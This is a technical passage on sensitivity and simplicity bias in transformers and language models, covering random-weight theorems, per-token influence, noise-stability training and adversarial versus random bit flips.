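A dictator has a total influence of only 1, so a bound based on the average cannot rule it out. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the inputs of sensitivity 0 instead. They treat a transformer as having answered only if its score is at least some fixed margin away from 0, and they draw its weights at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for every large enough length n, the transformer has at least

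n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0, where D is the number of values it keeps per position and L is its number of layers. Parity and dictator have no such strings. Almost every setting of the weights therefore fails to compute them on long enough inputs.

This is a real preference, because a classifier with coin-toss labels has at least one string of sensitivity 0 only about 63% of the time. But inputs may have to be very long for the theorem to apply. For a model the size of the language model LLaMA 7B (D = 4,096 and L = 32), the exponent is 59. There are fewer than n^59 strings in total until n reaches about 530, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter inputs. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to return the first bit reliably at moderate lengths but failed on parity.

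Practical versions of layer normalisation add a small constant to avoid dividing by 0, which strengthens the result. The constant limits how much normalisation can amplify a change, so one flip moves the score by at most order 1/n. Any non-constant classifier gives different answers on some pair of neighbouring strings, and their scores must differ by at least twice the margin. Every fixed transformer of this kind therefore fails to maintain a fixed margin on long enough inputs, whichever non-constant classifier it is meant to compute.

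Majority has very many strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that, without the small constant, a positive share of all weight settings computes majority at every length. One of their own lemmas seems to contradict this. It implies that for any given long string, a random transformer with D much larger than L almost certainly changes its score by a vanishing amount when any single bit flips. But for a fixed near-tie at each length, a transformer that computes majority must change its score by at least twice the margin when the decisive bit flips, and the lemma implies that the probability of this tends to 0. The experiments in which transformers learned majority used moderate lengths, where the lemma does not rule this out.

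### Which tokens matter in language models

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure for language models because it does not extend naturally from bits to real numbers and misses how unevenly these models depend on their input. They measured the geometric influence of each token in 256-token texts for GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, and no token had an influence of 0. The first token's high influence partly matches an earlier observation that language models direct a great deal of attention to the start of a text.

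Haris and colleagues compare the count with Friedgut's junta theorem, which by their calculation allows up to 1,024 tokens to each have at least a tenth of the total influence. This limit is uninformative for a text of 256 tokens, and by simple arithmetic at most ten tokens can each have that share. The more important finding is that at least five tokens do, so together they have at least half of the influence.

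They propose noise stability as a replacement. For real-valued inputs, they mix each coordinate with fresh normal noise so that the old and new values have correlation ρ, and average the product of the two outputs. If noise lowers this average by a share δ, compared with no noise, then the share of the function's weight on terms of degree T or more is at most

δ/(1 − ρ^T).

Haris and colleagues use bounds of this kind to estimate how much weight lies on terms of degree 15 or more.

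| Model | Bound from total influence | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| BERT | 4% | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Noise stability gives a tighter bound than total influence for all four models. This is expected for classifiers on bits, because the formula above approaches the total influence bound as the noise rate goes to zero, so choosing the best noise rate cannot give a worse bound. But noise stability is a single number for the whole input, so it cannot show that the first and last tokens matter most, as the influences of individual tokens do.

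Haris and colleagues also used noise stability in training. At each step they replaced some tokens at random, ran the model on both versions of the text, and trained it to give similar outputs. This requires one extra run of the model per step. They tested it on tasks where a network fits its training data long before it suddenly starts to generalise, a delay known as grokking. On addition modulo 113, the number of steps before generalisation fell from about 4,500 to 3,300. On parities of two or three bits with some wrong labels, training was about 35% faster. On predicting the next token in Wikipedia text, the model reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. The tests measured learning speed, and none involved an adversary.

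### When simple answers are wrong

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network to the wrong rule. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped by noise, but with labels from the clean strings. They then tested the transformers on clean strings.

Suppose a filter should flag a message only if it contains all three of certain words, and each word occurs independently in half of all messages. In the training data, a faulty scanner misreads each word with probability 1/4. A message that appears to contain all three words really does so with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so the best prediction is never to flag anything. Never flagging is right on 87.5% of the noisy examples, compared with 85.5% for the true rule. On clean messages, the true rule is always right, while never flagging misses every message that should be flagged. Any learner that predicts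 the noisy examples as well as possible will therefore learn the wrong filter.

Transformers did well on parity and on majority of an odd number of bits, where the true rule is also the best guess from noisy bits. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs with different settings to find the majority of 5 bits out of 20 or 40, or of 3 bits out of 50, from 2,000 noisy examples. At modest noise rates, the best LSTM did worse than the median transformer. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, only transformers succeeded with noisy inputs.

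On random rules that depend on a few bits, transformers usually failed to learn the true rule, although their accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the best possible. They failed most often when the best predictor of the noisy data was less sensitive than the true rule. Peters and colleagues also built a case in which a wrong rule predicts the noisy data about as well as the right one, and the transformers learned the wrong rule. Adding a penalty on sensitive solutions let them move away from it. This is unexpected, because Peters and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for less sensitive solutions, and the penalty also favors those solutions.

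### Low sensitivity and chosen flips

Low sensitivity does guarantee some robustness to random noise. Peters and colleagues use the fact that if a network is wrong on a share ε of clean random strings, then at noise rate δ its error is at most

ε + δ · I[f].

A network with 2% error and a total influence of 3 is wrong on at most 5% of strings at a noise rate of 1%, because the noise changes its output at most 3% of the time. Total influence gives no similar bound against an adversary who chooses which bits to flip. A transformer that has learned to return the first bit (a dictator function) has a total influence of only 1, but flipping that bit always changes its output.

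Even in random networks, a chosen bit flip is much more likely to change the output than a random one. In a random sign network with one hidden layer and 1,001 input bits, flipping a random bit changes the output 9% of the time. By a rough normal approximation, an adversary who can try flipping each bit in turn succeeds on about half of all inputs. In a random ReLU network with a few layers, a random flip changes the output 2% of the time, and the adversary succeeds on about one in six inputs.

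If a handful of tokens in a language model's input holds at least half of the influence, noise spread evenly over 256 tokens mostly hits tokens that matter little, while an adversary can target the few that matter. An adversary can also find the first and last tokens without any access to the model.

A preference shared by a whole architecture does not determine how robust a particular network is. Shi and colleagues studied two digit-classification networks that had the same architecture but very different adversarial distances.
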